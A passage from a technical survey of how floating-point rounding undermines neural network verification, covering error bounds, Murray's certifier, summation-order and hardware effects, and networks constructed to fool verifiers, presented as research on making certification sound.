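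These results don't show whether MIPVerify's wrong verdicts came from rounding in the network or in the verifier. Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance is $10^{-6}$, larger than the differences in brightness and lead that the attack relies on, so some of the verdicts may also have been wrong for the real-number network.

### A network built to fail

Looser verifiers are harder to attack in this way. CROWN, which propagates linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove robustness for an image so close to the boundary.

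An attacker who also designs the network can remove that protection. Jia and Rinard built a small network whose last hidden neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot z + b), \qquad b = -\max\,(w \cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the previous layer's output and the maximum is over the allowed inputs. The two class scores are $h$ and the constant $10^{-7}$. In real arithmetic the neuron's sum never exceeds zero, so $h = 0$ and the second class always wins. All the earlier ReLUs stay active, so the network up to this neuron is affine and CROWN has nothing to relax. It reports that the network is robust.

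The exact sum is zero at the corner of the input box where $w \cdot z$ is largest, but rounding can make the computed sum exceed $10^{-7}$. The random search started from that corner and found inputs where this happens for each of the five implementations.

A score of $10^{-7}$ might look suspicious, so the attacker can multiply both scores by $10^7$ and clip them to $[-2, 2]$. The attacker can also spread the factor over several layers. The margin then looks ordinary, but the rounding errors have grown by the same factor, so a verdict's safety depends on the size of the margin relative to the error.

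### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Murray's counterexamples, mentioned earlier, isolate the rounding in the network, because the certifier they refute (the Lipschitz certifier of Tobler and colleagues) computes in fractions. The search starts from a test image, crosses the decision boundary and then bisects back towards the image. It collected 30 counterexamples for each of three ordinary image classifiers. The distance between the certified input and the misclassified one depends on the number format:

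| Format | Distance |
|---|---|
| binary16 | $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ to $9 \cdot 10^{-3}$ |
| binary32 | $4 \cdot 10^{-8}$ to $2 \cdot 10^{-6}$ |
| binary64 | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \cdot 10^{-15}$ |

More digits make the counterexamples closer together, but they still exist.

Refuting a certificate at a distance that matters for images is harder. The rounding errors at the two images must together exceed the slack with which the first image passed the check, plus the amount by which the Lipschitz constant overestimates the network's sensitivity. In the ordinary classifiers, the errors are far too small. The large cancelling biases that Murray planted in three classifiers made the errors about a million times larger, and the search then refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates. Each altered classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal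 the problem.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately, because a larger constant can't usefully cover both. The deployed network's output can jump between two adjacent floating-point inputs, and a constant large enough to cover such a jump would give a uselessly loose bound for inputs a normal distance apart.

### The error of one weighted sum

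The bound starts from the standard model of floating-point error. If the machine rounds to nearest and a basic operation $\circ$ doesn't overflow, the computed result is

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + \delta) + \nu, \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

The term $\nu$ is the absolute error from subnormal results. It is at most $2^{-150}$ in binary32 for multiplications and divisions, and zero for additions and subtractions.

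A neuron with $n$ inputs computes the dot product $w \cdot z$. The machine rounds each product $w_j z_j$ once when it forms it, and again at every addition the product passes through, of which there are at most $n - 1$. Apart from underflow, each product therefore enters the result multiplied by at most $n$ factors of the form $1 + \delta$. Together these factors lie between $(1-u)^n$ and $(1+u)^n$, so they differ from 1 by at most

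$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1,$$

which is close to $nu$ when $nu$ is small. Adding up the products gives

$$|\mathrm{fl}(w \cdot z) - w \cdot z| \;\le\; \gamma_n \sum_j |w_j|\,|z_j| \;+\; \text{(underflow)}.$$

The underflow term, $(1+\gamma_n)\,n$ times the limit on $\nu$, is negligible in binary32. The count of $n$ roundings holds for any order of additions, but not for algorithms such as Winograd's, which compute different intermediate values.

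For $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ in binary32, $\gamma_3$ is about $3 \cdot 2^{-24}$ and the absolute values of the terms sum to $2^{25} + 1$, so the error is at most about 6. Evaluating the sum from left to right gives an actual error of 1. The bound depends on the size of the terms and ignores cancellation, which is why large cancelling biases are effective in an attack.

### From layer to layer

Let $z_\ell$ be the values after layer $\ell$ of the real-number network, and let $\hat z_\ell$ be those of the deployed network on the same input. We want a number $D_\ell$ such that $\lVert \hat z_\ell - z_\ell \rVert \le D_\ell$ for every allowed input, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is Euclidean length for a vector and the spectral norm for a matrix. Both networks receive the same representable input, so $D_0 = 0$.

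Layer $\ell$ passes on the difference it receives, stretched by at most $\lVert W_\ell \rVert$. It also adds rounding errors of its own. Including one more rounding when the machine adds the bias, the new error in neuron $i$ is at most

$$\kappa \sum_j |w_{ij}|\,|\hat z_j| + u\,|b_i| + \text{(underflow)}, \qquad \kappa = (1+u)^{n+1} - 1.$$

Write $|W_\ell|$ for the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The sums over $j$ form the vector $|W_\ell|\,|\hat z_{\ell-1}|$, whose length is at most $\lVert |W_\ell| \rVert \cdot \lVert \hat z_{\ell-1} \rVert$. If $r_{\ell-1}$ bounds the length of $z_{\ell-1}$, then $\hat z_{\ell-1}$ is no longer than $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. ReLU causes no rounding and never increases the difference between two numbers. Adding the inherited and new errors gives the recursion

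$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell,$$

with

$$\alpha_\ell = \lVert W_\ell \rVert + \kappa\, \lVert |W_\ell| \rVert, \qquad \beta_\ell = \kappa\, \lVert |W_\ell| \rVert\, r_{\ell-1} + u\, \lVert b_\ell \rVert + \text{(underflow)}.$$

The same norms give the bounds $r_\ell$. For inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the recursion starts at $r_0 = \lVert x \rVert + \varepsilon$ and continues with $r_\ell = \lVert W_\ell \rVert\, r_{\ell-1} + \lVert b_\ell \rVert$.

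For example, suppose every layer has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, a weight matrix of norm 1 and no bias. Let $\lVert |W_\ell| \rVert = 5$, close to the value of about 4.5 for random normally distributed weights, and let $r_0 = 10$. Then every $r_\ell$ is 10. In binary32, $\kappa$ is about $129 \cdot 2^{-24} \approx 7.7 \cdot 10^{-6}$, so each layer adds about $7.7 \cdot 10^{-6} \cdot 5 \cdot 10 \approx 4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ of new error. The factor $\alpha_\ell$ is about 1.00004, so the error from earlier layers hardly grows.

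| Format | $\kappa$ | New error per layer | Bound after 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary64 | $1.4 \cdot 10^{-14}$ | $7 \cdot 10^{-13}$ | $6 \cdot 10^{-12}$ |
| binary32 | $7.7 \cdot 10^{-6}$ | $4 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | 0.003 |
| binary16 | 0.065 | 3.2 | 85 |

In binary16, $\alpha_\ell$ is about 1.32 and the bound compounds until it is much larger than the values themselves.

### Ruling out overflow

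The standard model fails if any result overflows, so Murray checks for this before applying it. In each neuron, the absolute values of the products add up to at most the length of the weight row times $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $S_\ell$ be the largest such bound in the layer and $F_{\max}$ the largest finite number in the format. The layer can't overflow if

$$S_\ell\,(1 + \gamma_n) + \max_i |b_i| + \text{(underflow)} < F_{\max},$$

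and if no single product can reach $F_{\max}$.

The check for layer $\ell$ uses $D_{\ell-1}$, and the derivation of $D_\ell$ then relies on that check. This isn't circular, because the argument starts from $D_0 = 0$, which needs no assumption about overflow. In the example, no row is longer than 1, so in binary32 the sums stay near 10 or below, far below the limit of $3.4 \cdot 10^{38}$. Sums of that size are also far below binary16's limit of about 65,500, so the obstacle to using binary16 is its precision rather than its range.

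### The transfer rule

Let $g(x)$ be an output of the real-number network that must not be negative, such as the lead of the right class over a rival, and let $\hat g(x)$ be the same quantity for the deployed network. Suppose the two differ by at most $E$ at every representable input in $X$. Then:

- **Safe.** If the minimum of $g$ over $X$ is greater than $E$, the deployed network is safe, because $\hat g(x) \ge g(x) - E > 0$ for every representable $x$.
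- **Unsafe.** If some representable $x$ in $X$ has $g(x) < -E$, the deployed network is unsafe, because $\hat g(x) \le g(x) + E < 0$.
- **Undecided.** If the minimum lies between $-E$ and $E$, neither conclusion follows.

The small network from the first section shows that the undecided band is unavoidable. Let the property be $y \le 2$, so $g = 2 - y$ and its minimum is 0. In binary32, the deployed network satisfies the property if it rounds to nearest. If it rounds up, its output can reach $2 + 2^{-22}$, which violates the property. Both versions are within about $2^{-20}$ of the real-number network, so no rule that uses only $g$ and this $E$ can distinguish them.

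A verifier can enlarge the forbidden region to include every output with $g \le E$, without computing the minimum exactly. Any "safe" verdict that is sound for the real-number network then holds for the deployed one. This works equally well with exact certificates, safe LP bounds or directed rounding. Even a verifier that is complete for the real-number network has to return "unknown" when the minimum lies in the band from $-E$ to $E$, or when it finds values below $-E$ only at inputs the machine can't represent.

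The limit $E$ has to be proven. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing it, for example by verifying an image at distance 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. In their constructed network, rounding changes an output by more than $10^{-7}$, so any valid $E$ exceeds the margin and the rule can't prove the network safe.

They also suggest removing the band by quantising the network. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, then every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the rounding error is less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. The deployed network and the verifier's model then agree exactly. However, the network has to be trained to work with such coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that training robust quantised networks has been studied relatively little.

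### Murray's certificate

Murray applies the transfer argument to a Lipschitz certifier. In the last layer, what matters is the lead of one class over another, so the bound uses the difference between two rows of weights:

$$E = \lVert w_c - w_i \rVert\, D_{L-1} + \kappa\, \lVert |w_c| + |w_i| \rVert\,(r_{L-1} + D_{L-1}) + u\,(|b_c| + |b_i|) + \text{(underflow)}.$$

The second term adds the rows' absolute values because the machine rounds the two scores separately, and their errors needn't cancel. With eight hidden layers like those in the example and an output layer that also has norm 1, $E$ is at most about 0.0045 in binary32.

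The certifier observes the deployed network's lead at one input $x$ and has to guarantee a positive lead at every representable $x'$ within $\varepsilon$. The Lipschitz constant $L$ applies only to the real-number network. The proof therefore goes from the deployed lead at $x$ to the real-number lead at $x$, then to the real-number lead at $x'$, and finally back to the deployed lead at $x'$. This costs an error bound at each end:

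$$\hat g(x) > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

$E_{\text{centre}}$ needs to hold only at $x$, while $E_{\text{ball}}$ must hold at every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. In the example, $L$ is at most $\sqrt2$, so the required lead at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ rises from 0.424 to about 0.433.

Adding a bias of $10^6$ to each neuron in the last hidden layer raises the bound on that layer's length to about $1.1 \cdot 10^7$, and $E$ from 0.0045 to about 175. Murray's certifier correctly rejects all the counterexamples from both searches, but it certifies nothing at the usual distances on the networks with planted biases. The search refuted only a small fraction of the old certificates, so some of the rejected images may be robust.

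Measurements made before deployment can tighten the worst-case bounds. Murray runs the same weights in binary64, where the error bound is tiny, and measures the difference between the binary32 and binary64 values at $x$. This difference plus the binary64 bound is a valid bound on the binary32 error at $x$. The same run gives the actual lengths of the activations at $x$. Once enlarged to allow for moving the input by $\varepsilon$, these lengths replace the pessimistic values of $r_\ell$ and reduce the error bound over the whole ball.

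Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier is an unverified Python program, although its real-arithmetic core reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. It computes the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 classifier in 19.5 seconds in binary64, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions.

### The cost in certified images

Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly on five image classifiers. GPUPoly's binary32 mode is affected by rounding in the analysis as well as in the network, so Murray also built a version that analyses the network in binary64 and widens each product by the binary32 error. This version doesn't fully account for rounding in the binary32 additions, so it isn't sound for the binary32 network, but it makes the comparison more favourable to GPUPoly.

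The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and that each method proved robust. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten letters and digits, here divided into classes in two ways.

| Classifier | Murray, no network rounding | Murray, binary32 | Murray, binary32 with measurements | GPUPoly, no network rounding | GPUPoly, favourable binary32 | GPUPoly, own binary32 mode |
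|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Neither tool lost any certificates when it accounted for rounding in networks running in binary64, but neither certified anything in binary16. Murray's certifier does not analyse a network if $nu \ge 1$ in any layer, which rules out the CIFAR-10 classifier in binary16, because its 3,072 inputs give $nu = 1.5$.

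Murray attributes the difference in binary32 to where each tool adds the error. Murray's certifier adds a single term to the lead, and that term grows from layer to layer with the weight norms. GPUPoly widens every product in its back-substitution, and the widening compounds over the network's width and depth.

The training method for these networks was designed for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's certifier, but GPUPoly had the advantage of only having to verify a box inside the ball that Murray's certifier covers. The fairest measure is probably the share of certificates each tool keeps when it accounts for rounding, which differs greatly between the tools on every classifier except MNIST. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, against 92 to 547 for the favourable GPUPoly version on a GPU. Those times exclude computing the spectral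 norms, which is done once per network.

The certified rate, counting misclassified images too, fell most for CIFAR-10, by 27.2 percentage points. It fell by only 1.16 points for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, whereas the allowance $L\varepsilon$ grows with the distance $\varepsilon$ to be certified. The input bound $r_0$ is 207 times $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 and 35 times $\varepsilon$ for EMNIST. The rounding terms are therefore slightly larger than $L\varepsilon$ on average for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it for EMNIST.

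Width has a smaller effect. Murray trained networks with five hidden layers on the HIGGS physics dataset. As their width increased from 128 to 1,024, the loss in the certified rate rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements reduced this loss to at most 1.4 points.

### Putting the errors into the MILP

A single bound $E$ for the whole network treats every input as if it caused the worst error in every layer. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead accounts for rounding inside the optimisation problem. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network with one that computes on intervals of real numbers wide enough to cover the rounding errors, and encodes this interval network exactly as a MILP.

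A simplified version for the small network shows the principle. Give each weighted sum an error variable:

$$a_1 = x_1 + x_2 + e_1, \qquad a_2 = x_1 - x_2 + e_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 + e_3.$$

Under rounding to nearest, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are at most about $2u$ in size, because the sums are at most 2. Interval bounds limit the last sum to about 4, so $e_3$ is at most about $4u$. When both neurons are active, $y = 2x_1 + e_1 + e_2 + e_3$, so the largest value is about $2 + 8u$, or $2 + 2^{-21}$ in binary32. This proves that the deployed network never outputs $y \ge 2.5$. It doesn't settle whether the network can output $y > 2$, because the solver may set all three errors to their upper limits even though no input causes that combination.

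The encoding is therefore exact for the interval network but incomplete for the deployed one. Its soundness also depends on the solver. In binary32, the error variables in this example are smaller than $10^{-6}$, Gurobi's default tolerance, so the numerical error of an ordinary floating-point solver could mask them. A proof would also need safe bounds or an exact solver.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. Accounting for more errors can't increase the number of true "safe" verdicts that an ideal MILP solver finds, so the improvement is presumably that more of the verdicts are correct. According to Murray, Yang and colleagues tested FMIPVerify on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of those Murray tested.

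### Rounding as a change to the weights

Another approach is to find a network whose output in exact arithmetic equals the computed output. The neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right in binary32 returns 0. In exact arithmetic, the neuron also returns 0 if its first weight is changed to $2^{24} - 1$, a relative change of only $2^{-24}$. Numerical analysts call the size of such a change the backward error.

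Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*. For a ReLU network, the computed output at $x$ is the exact output at $x$ of a network with weights $W_\ell + \Delta W_\ell$, where each weight changes by a relative amount of at most about $nu$. They treat a bias as one more weight. Activation functions that introduce rounding error when evaluated, such as tanh, add a term to this bound, which can become large where the function is nearly flat.

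Because the changed weights depend on the input, a verifier can't check just one altered network. It could instead prove the property for every network whose weights lie within the allowed range, for instance by using interval weights. That proof would also cover the deployed network's outputs. The theorem assumes no overflow or underflow, which the verifier would have to rule out separately for all allowed inputs.

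A small backward error doesn't guarantee a small output error. To first order, the relative output error is at most the backward error times the condition number, which measures how strongly relative changes in the weights and input affect the output. Beuzeville and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on Fashion MNIST. The convolutional network had about a tenth of the fully connected network's backward error but a similar output error, so its condition number was about ten times larger.

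They also derive smaller bounds by treating rounding errors as random. If the errors have mean zero and earlier errors don't shift the mean of later ones, they partly cancel, and $nu$ becomes roughly $\lambda\sqrt{n}\,u$. For a single product of rounding factors, this bound holds with probability at least

$$1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, satisfies the assumptions. If the weights and inputs also behave like independent random numbers and the weights have mean zero, the factor $\sqrt{n}$ disappears as well. In the experiments, the bounds that make these assumptions about the weights and inputs were much closer to the measured errors than the worst-case bound was.

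However, the experiments use $\lambda = 1$, where the formula gives a negative probability and so guarantees nothing. The fully connected network in these experiments has about 900,000 weights, and the bound must hold for the rounding factors of every weight, so keeping the total chance of failure below $10^{-9}$ requires $\lambda \approx 8.4$. For a layer with 784 inputs, $\lambda\sqrt{n}$ is then about 235, which is only 3.3 times smaller than $n$.

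Even this probability applies to only one run on one input, while a "safe" verdict covers every allowed input. With ordinary rounding, the errors at each input are fixed. Jia and Rinard's random search tried many nearby inputs until the errors happened to add up in the wrong direction, so a bound that holds for most inputs doesn't rule out their counterexamples.

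## Unknown summation order and hardware

Any bound on a network's rounding error holds only for certain ways of running the network. A model file doesn't fix the order of additions or the algorithm for each layer, so both can change when the network runs on another computer, or when it runs again on the same one.

### Sources of variation

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. The same model and input produced up to 26 different output vectors. The predicted label rarely changed, so accuracy figures didn't reveal the differences.

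On CPUs, the outputs differed mainly because the additions were done in different orders. A processor with vector instructions keeps several running totals at once. With four totals, it adds the first, fifth and ninth terms to one, the second, sixth and tenth to another, and combines the totals at the end. Wider instructions use more totals, which changes the order. Splitting the work between cores changes it again. Across nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, Schlögl and colleagues found five different outputs with two cores but only three with 16, because each core's share of the work had become too small for the widest instructions.

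Each CPU gave the same output on every run, but 39 of the 99 GPU results varied between runs. TensorFlow times several convolution algorithms just before processing the first input and uses the fastest for each layer, so its choice can depend on what else the machine is doing. In 33 runs of one model on one GPU, TensorFlow used six sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs.

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that the same calculation can give different results on different GPUs. They used a matrix product to sum the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The answer should be 1, but an Nvidia A100 gave $1 - 2^{-24}$ and an H100 gave $1 - 2^{-20}$. For some models, even dividing an A100 into virtual GPUs changed the output. Their experiments ran one input at a time because batch size also affects rounding. *Fingerprinting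 Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar differences in the output scores of language models.

The order of additions isn't the only thing that varies. Each row of this table gives two ways to compute the same quantity, with rounding to nearest:

| What changes | Calculation | One result | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | $(1 + 2^{-12})^2 - (1 + 2^{-11})$ in binary32 | 0 with two roundings | $2^{-24}$ with one |
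| Wider accumulator | $2^{11} + 1 - 2^{11}$ from left to right, binary16 inputs | 0 with a binary16 total | 1 with a binary32 total |
| Convolution algorithm | Weights (1, 0, 0) applied to inputs (1, 0, $2^{25}$) in binary32 | 1 directly | 0 with Winograd's algorithm |
| Flush-to-zero | $1.5 \cdot 2^{-126} - 2^{-126}$ in binary32 | $2^{-127}$ with subnormals | 0 without |

A fused multiply-add computes $ab + c$ and rounds only the final result, without first rounding the product. Accelerators often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which is the wider accumulator in the table.

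Winograd's algorithm saves multiplications by combining inputs before it applies the weights. For the weights (1, 0, 0) and inputs $d_0, d_1, d_2$, it computes the first output as

$$(d_0 - d_2) + \tfrac12(d_1 + d_2) + \tfrac12(d_2 - d_1),$$

which equals $d_0$ in real arithmetic. With $d_0 = 1$ and $d_2 = 2^{25}$, the first bracket rounds to $-2^{25}$. The other two terms are $2^{24}$ each, so the total is 0.

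### Flush-to-zero

Murray compared individual multiplications and additions in TensorFlow with correctly rounded results. The results matched in binary16. In binary32 and binary64, TensorFlow treats subnormal inputs as zero and replaces subnormal results with zero, with no supported way to turn this off.

The standard error model assumes that an addition or subtraction with a subnormal result is exact. On a machine that flushes, any operation can have an absolute error of almost $\lambda$, the smallest normal number, which is $2^{-126}$ in binary32. A dot product of length $n$ has $n$ multiplications and $n - 1$ additions, so Murray replaces its underflow term with

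$$(1 + \gamma_n)(2n - 1)\,\lambda.$$

The machine may also flush some of the input's entries to zero, so the recursion for the network's error starts at $D_0 = \lambda\sqrt{n_1}$ instead of 0, where $n_1$ is the number of inputs. The new constants are at least as large as the old ones, so a certificate computed with them is valid whether or not the machine flushes. Murray has not yet checked this extension in Rocq.

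In binary32, $\lambda$ is about $10^{-38}$, so the effect on an ordinary network is negligible. But a network can be designed to magnify it. If a later weight multiplies the difference in the last row of the table by $2^{127}$, the result is 1 on one machine and 0 on the other. Murray's recursion covers this case, because it multiplies the allowance by the norm of the later layer. Intervals need a separate correction, because $[2^{-127}, 2^{-127}]$ doesn't contain the flushed result. A verifier for a machine that flushes subnormals has to extend any interval with a subnormal end to include zero.

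### Intervals along one order

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity examine which of the usual verification methods compute bounds that contain the output of a deployed network. They first find that interval bounds contain this output if the verifier computes them with directed rounding, using the same floating-point format and order of operations as the machine that runs the network.

No rounding mode can move a result past a representable number. Suppose the machine adds two values $s$ and $t$, and the verifier's lower bounds for them are $l$ and $l'$. The verifier rounds $l + l'$ down to some representable number $m$. Since $m \le l + l' \le s + t$, the machine's rounded sum can't be below $m$. The same argument works for upper bounds and for products, so it extends to the whole network by induction. The bounds also hold for a fused multiply-add, because it only skips a rounding that the verifier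 has already allowed for.

The verifier may also use a coarser format than the machine. Every binary32 number is also a binary64 number, so binary32 intervals cover a binary64 network that adds in the same order. Binary64 intervals do not always cover a binary32 network, as in the earlier example where the binary64 interval for $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ was [1, 1].

If the order is unknown, the guarantee disappears. Take the sum

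$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$$

in binary32. From left to right, the partial sums are 2, $2^{24} + 2$ and 2. All three are representable, so nothing rounds and the verifier's interval is [2, 2]. A machine that starts with $2^{24}$ and adds the ones separately gets $2^{24}$ after each addition, because each result is a tie that rounds back down. It then subtracts $2^{24}$ and returns 0. The interval is correct for the real-number sum and for the verifier's own order, but it misses this result by 2.

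Whether a verifier detects the problem depends on the summation order it uses. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) gives a similar example in binary64. Evaluating $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ with intervals gives $[2^{53}, 2^{53} + 4]$, which contains the result of every order. Evaluating $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ gives the single number $2^{53} + 2$, although a machine that computes $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ returns $2^{53}$.

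In principle, a verifier could try every order. Four terms can be added in 15 ways, counting different groupings but not swaps of two operands. In our example, these produce 0, 1 and 2, so the tightest interval covering them is [0, 2]. The 784 terms of a neuron connected to every pixel of an MNIST image can be added in more than $10^{2000}$ ways. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. If they are right, the tightest bounds over all orders are hard to compute even for a single weighted sum, but a verifier can use looser bounds and still be sound.

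### Networks that recognise their environment

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different environments. A precision detector computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which gives different results in binary32 and binary64. An order detector adds small numbers to a large one and then subtracts the large one, so the result depends on when the small numbers were added. The detector's output controls a switch that changes the predicted class. The backdoor by Zombori and colleagues has a similar switch, but a pixel triggers it rather than the environment.

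The same weights then gave 98.11% accuracy in environments that left the switch off and 0.11% in environments that turned it on. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed at least two of the planted behaviours, meaning its bounds excluded outputs that the network produced in some environment.

These failures show that the tested verifiers aren't sound for every environment, because a single wrong bound is a counterexample. They provide little evidence about ordinary networks, whose weights don't include terms like $2^{24}$ that cancel. Anyone who ran a few test images on the production machine would also notice a drop to 0.11%. An attacker could avoid detection this way by making the switch also depend on a pattern in the input.

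Möller and colleagues show that hardware can change a prediction even without such conspicuous weights. First, they train a pretrained image classifier slightly further so that its decision boundary passes very close to a chosen input. Then they create 256 variants of the model by reordering neurons, which changes nothing in real arithmetic, or by flipping five bits in the weights. They look for a variant that classifies the input differently on two GPUs, and repeat both steps up to six times. In binary32, they found such a variant in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs, except one pair that gave identical results on one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

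But this attack shouldn't fool a robustness verifier. The input lies almost on the decision boundary of the real-number network too, so a sound verifier can't prove it robust at any useful distance. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) similarly finds that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless as long as the margin is large. The detectors of Szász and colleagues are more dangerous for verification because the margin is large in the verifier's arithmetic but negative on the machine that runs the network.

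### Bounds that hold for every order

The $\gamma_n$ bound from the previous section doesn't depend on the order of additions. In $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$, each term passes through at most three additions, and the absolute values add up to $2^{25} + 2$. The error is therefore at most about

$$3 \cdot 2^{-24} \cdot 2^{25} = 6,$$

which puts the result between −4 and 8. This contains all three possible results, 0, 1 and 2, but is six times as wide as it needs to be. The calculation takes one pass over the terms, so even if the NP-hardness conjecture is true, it rules out only an efficient way to find the tightest bound.

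Szász and colleagues claim that all the state-of-the-art verifiers they know of fail to guarantee the safety of deployed networks. This conflicts with Müller and colleagues' claim that GPUPoly covers every order of operations. Szász and colleagues didn't test GPUPoly, but it relies on Miné's error terms, and they prove that applying Miné's widening along one order doesn't guarantee an enclosure for the others.

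A longer sum shows why. Replace the two ones with eight, and let the verifier add the ones first:

| Method, in binary32 | Two ones | Eight ones |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that adds the ones to $2^{24}$ one by one | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals, ones first | [2, 2] | [8, 8] |
| Each term moved outward by one floating-point number, ones first | [−2, 7] | [4, 13] |
| Miné's error terms, ones first | about [−4, 8] | about [2, 14] |
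| $\gamma_n$ bound, any order | about [−4, 8] | about [−10, 26] |

The third row follows GPUPoly's rule for widening products, as Murray reconstructs it from the source code. The resulting interval is wide enough for two ones but too narrow for eight, where its lower bound is 4 and the machine can return 0.

The rule fails because it allows for each term's rounding only once, even if the term passes through many additions. When the machine starts with $2^{24}$, each of the next eight additions includes that number in the running total and loses 1. The verifier adds the ones while the total is still small, so its directed rounding doesn't account for the loss. If the verifier had also started with $2^{24}$, its interval would have contained 0.

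Replacing $2^{24}$ with $2^{53}$ gives the same numbers in binary64, so the higher precision GPUPoly usually uses doesn't help. This calculation covers one weighted sum and doesn't test the program itself, whose GPU code may add the terms in a different order. But an attacker who knows that order can arrange the weights to suit it. Murray accepts the developers' claim about other orders without testing it.

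Murray's certifier, published after the paper by Szász and colleagues, is a better example of a verifier that can handle an unknown summation order. It uses $\gamma_n$ throughout, so the theory covers every order in which a machine might add a neuron's products. However, the machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition, and the extension to other orders relies on a textbook result.

The certificate has a separate error bound for each of the two images it compares, so it applies even if the network processes them on different machines.

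This certifier is incomplete. A network with detectors like these has an error bound larger than its margin, so the certifier does not certify it even if the machine that will run it sums in a harmless order. The loss of completeness was small for most of the ordinary binary32 networks Murray tested.

The $\gamma_n$ bound covers a fused multiply-add, which removes a rounding, but not Winograd's algorithm. For the weights (1, 0, 0) and inputs (1, 0, $2^{25}$) in the table above, the absolute values of the products sum to 1, so the bound allows an error of less than $10^{-6}$, while Winograd's error is 1. Murray leaves fused operators and hardware-specific code to future work. A verifier for a GPU that might switch to Winograd's algorithm or a Fourier transform would need an error bound for each algorithm and would have to use the largest.

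Murray also leaves wider accumulators to future work, though in this case a better model of the hardware would tighten the bound. The product of two binary16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so binary32 can hold it exactly, apart from extreme exponents. For 128 inputs, adding the products in binary32 then contributes a relative error of about $128 \cdot 2^{-24}$, and storing the result in binary16 contributes $2^{-11}$. The total is about 0.0005, compared with 0.065 if every operation rounds to binary16. Murray's certifier proved nothing in binary16, so this difference could matter a great deal in practice.

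### Fixing the order

The alternative is to always run the network in one known order. Intervals computed in that order are then sound for the deployed network, by the first result of Szász and colleagues. Manino and colleagues similarly verify one software implementation, whose code determines the operations.

This requires kernels (the low-level routines that carry out each layer) that always add in the same order. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries of such reproducible operators exist, but that they considerably reduce performance and take considerable engineering work. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that uses measurements to infer the order of additions in existing software and hardware. The inferred order is useful only if it stays the same, and the varying GPU results of Schlögl and colleagues show that it may not.

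Knowing the summation order also helps some verifiers more than others. Forward interval analysis can reproduce the machine's operations step by step, but its bounds are loose. DeepPoly's bounds are tighter, but back-substitution rearranges the sums, so it needs error terms even when the order is known.

Partial knowledge of the summation order can also tighten the error bound. If a machine adds 1,024 products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only 10 additions. Including the rounding of the product itself, the factor in the error bound falls from $\gamma_{1024}$ to $\gamma_{11}$, which is about 93 times smaller. A library could guarantee this structure without specifying which products form each pair.

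A sum also comes out the same in every order if none of its additions round. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) tested this for sums in distributed computing. Adding the same numbers in two orders gave different results for 39 of 45 sums. When every number was first rounded to a multiple of $2^{-16}$, binary64 added them exactly in any order, because each partial sum was a multiple of $2^{-16}$ with a numerator below $2^{53}$.

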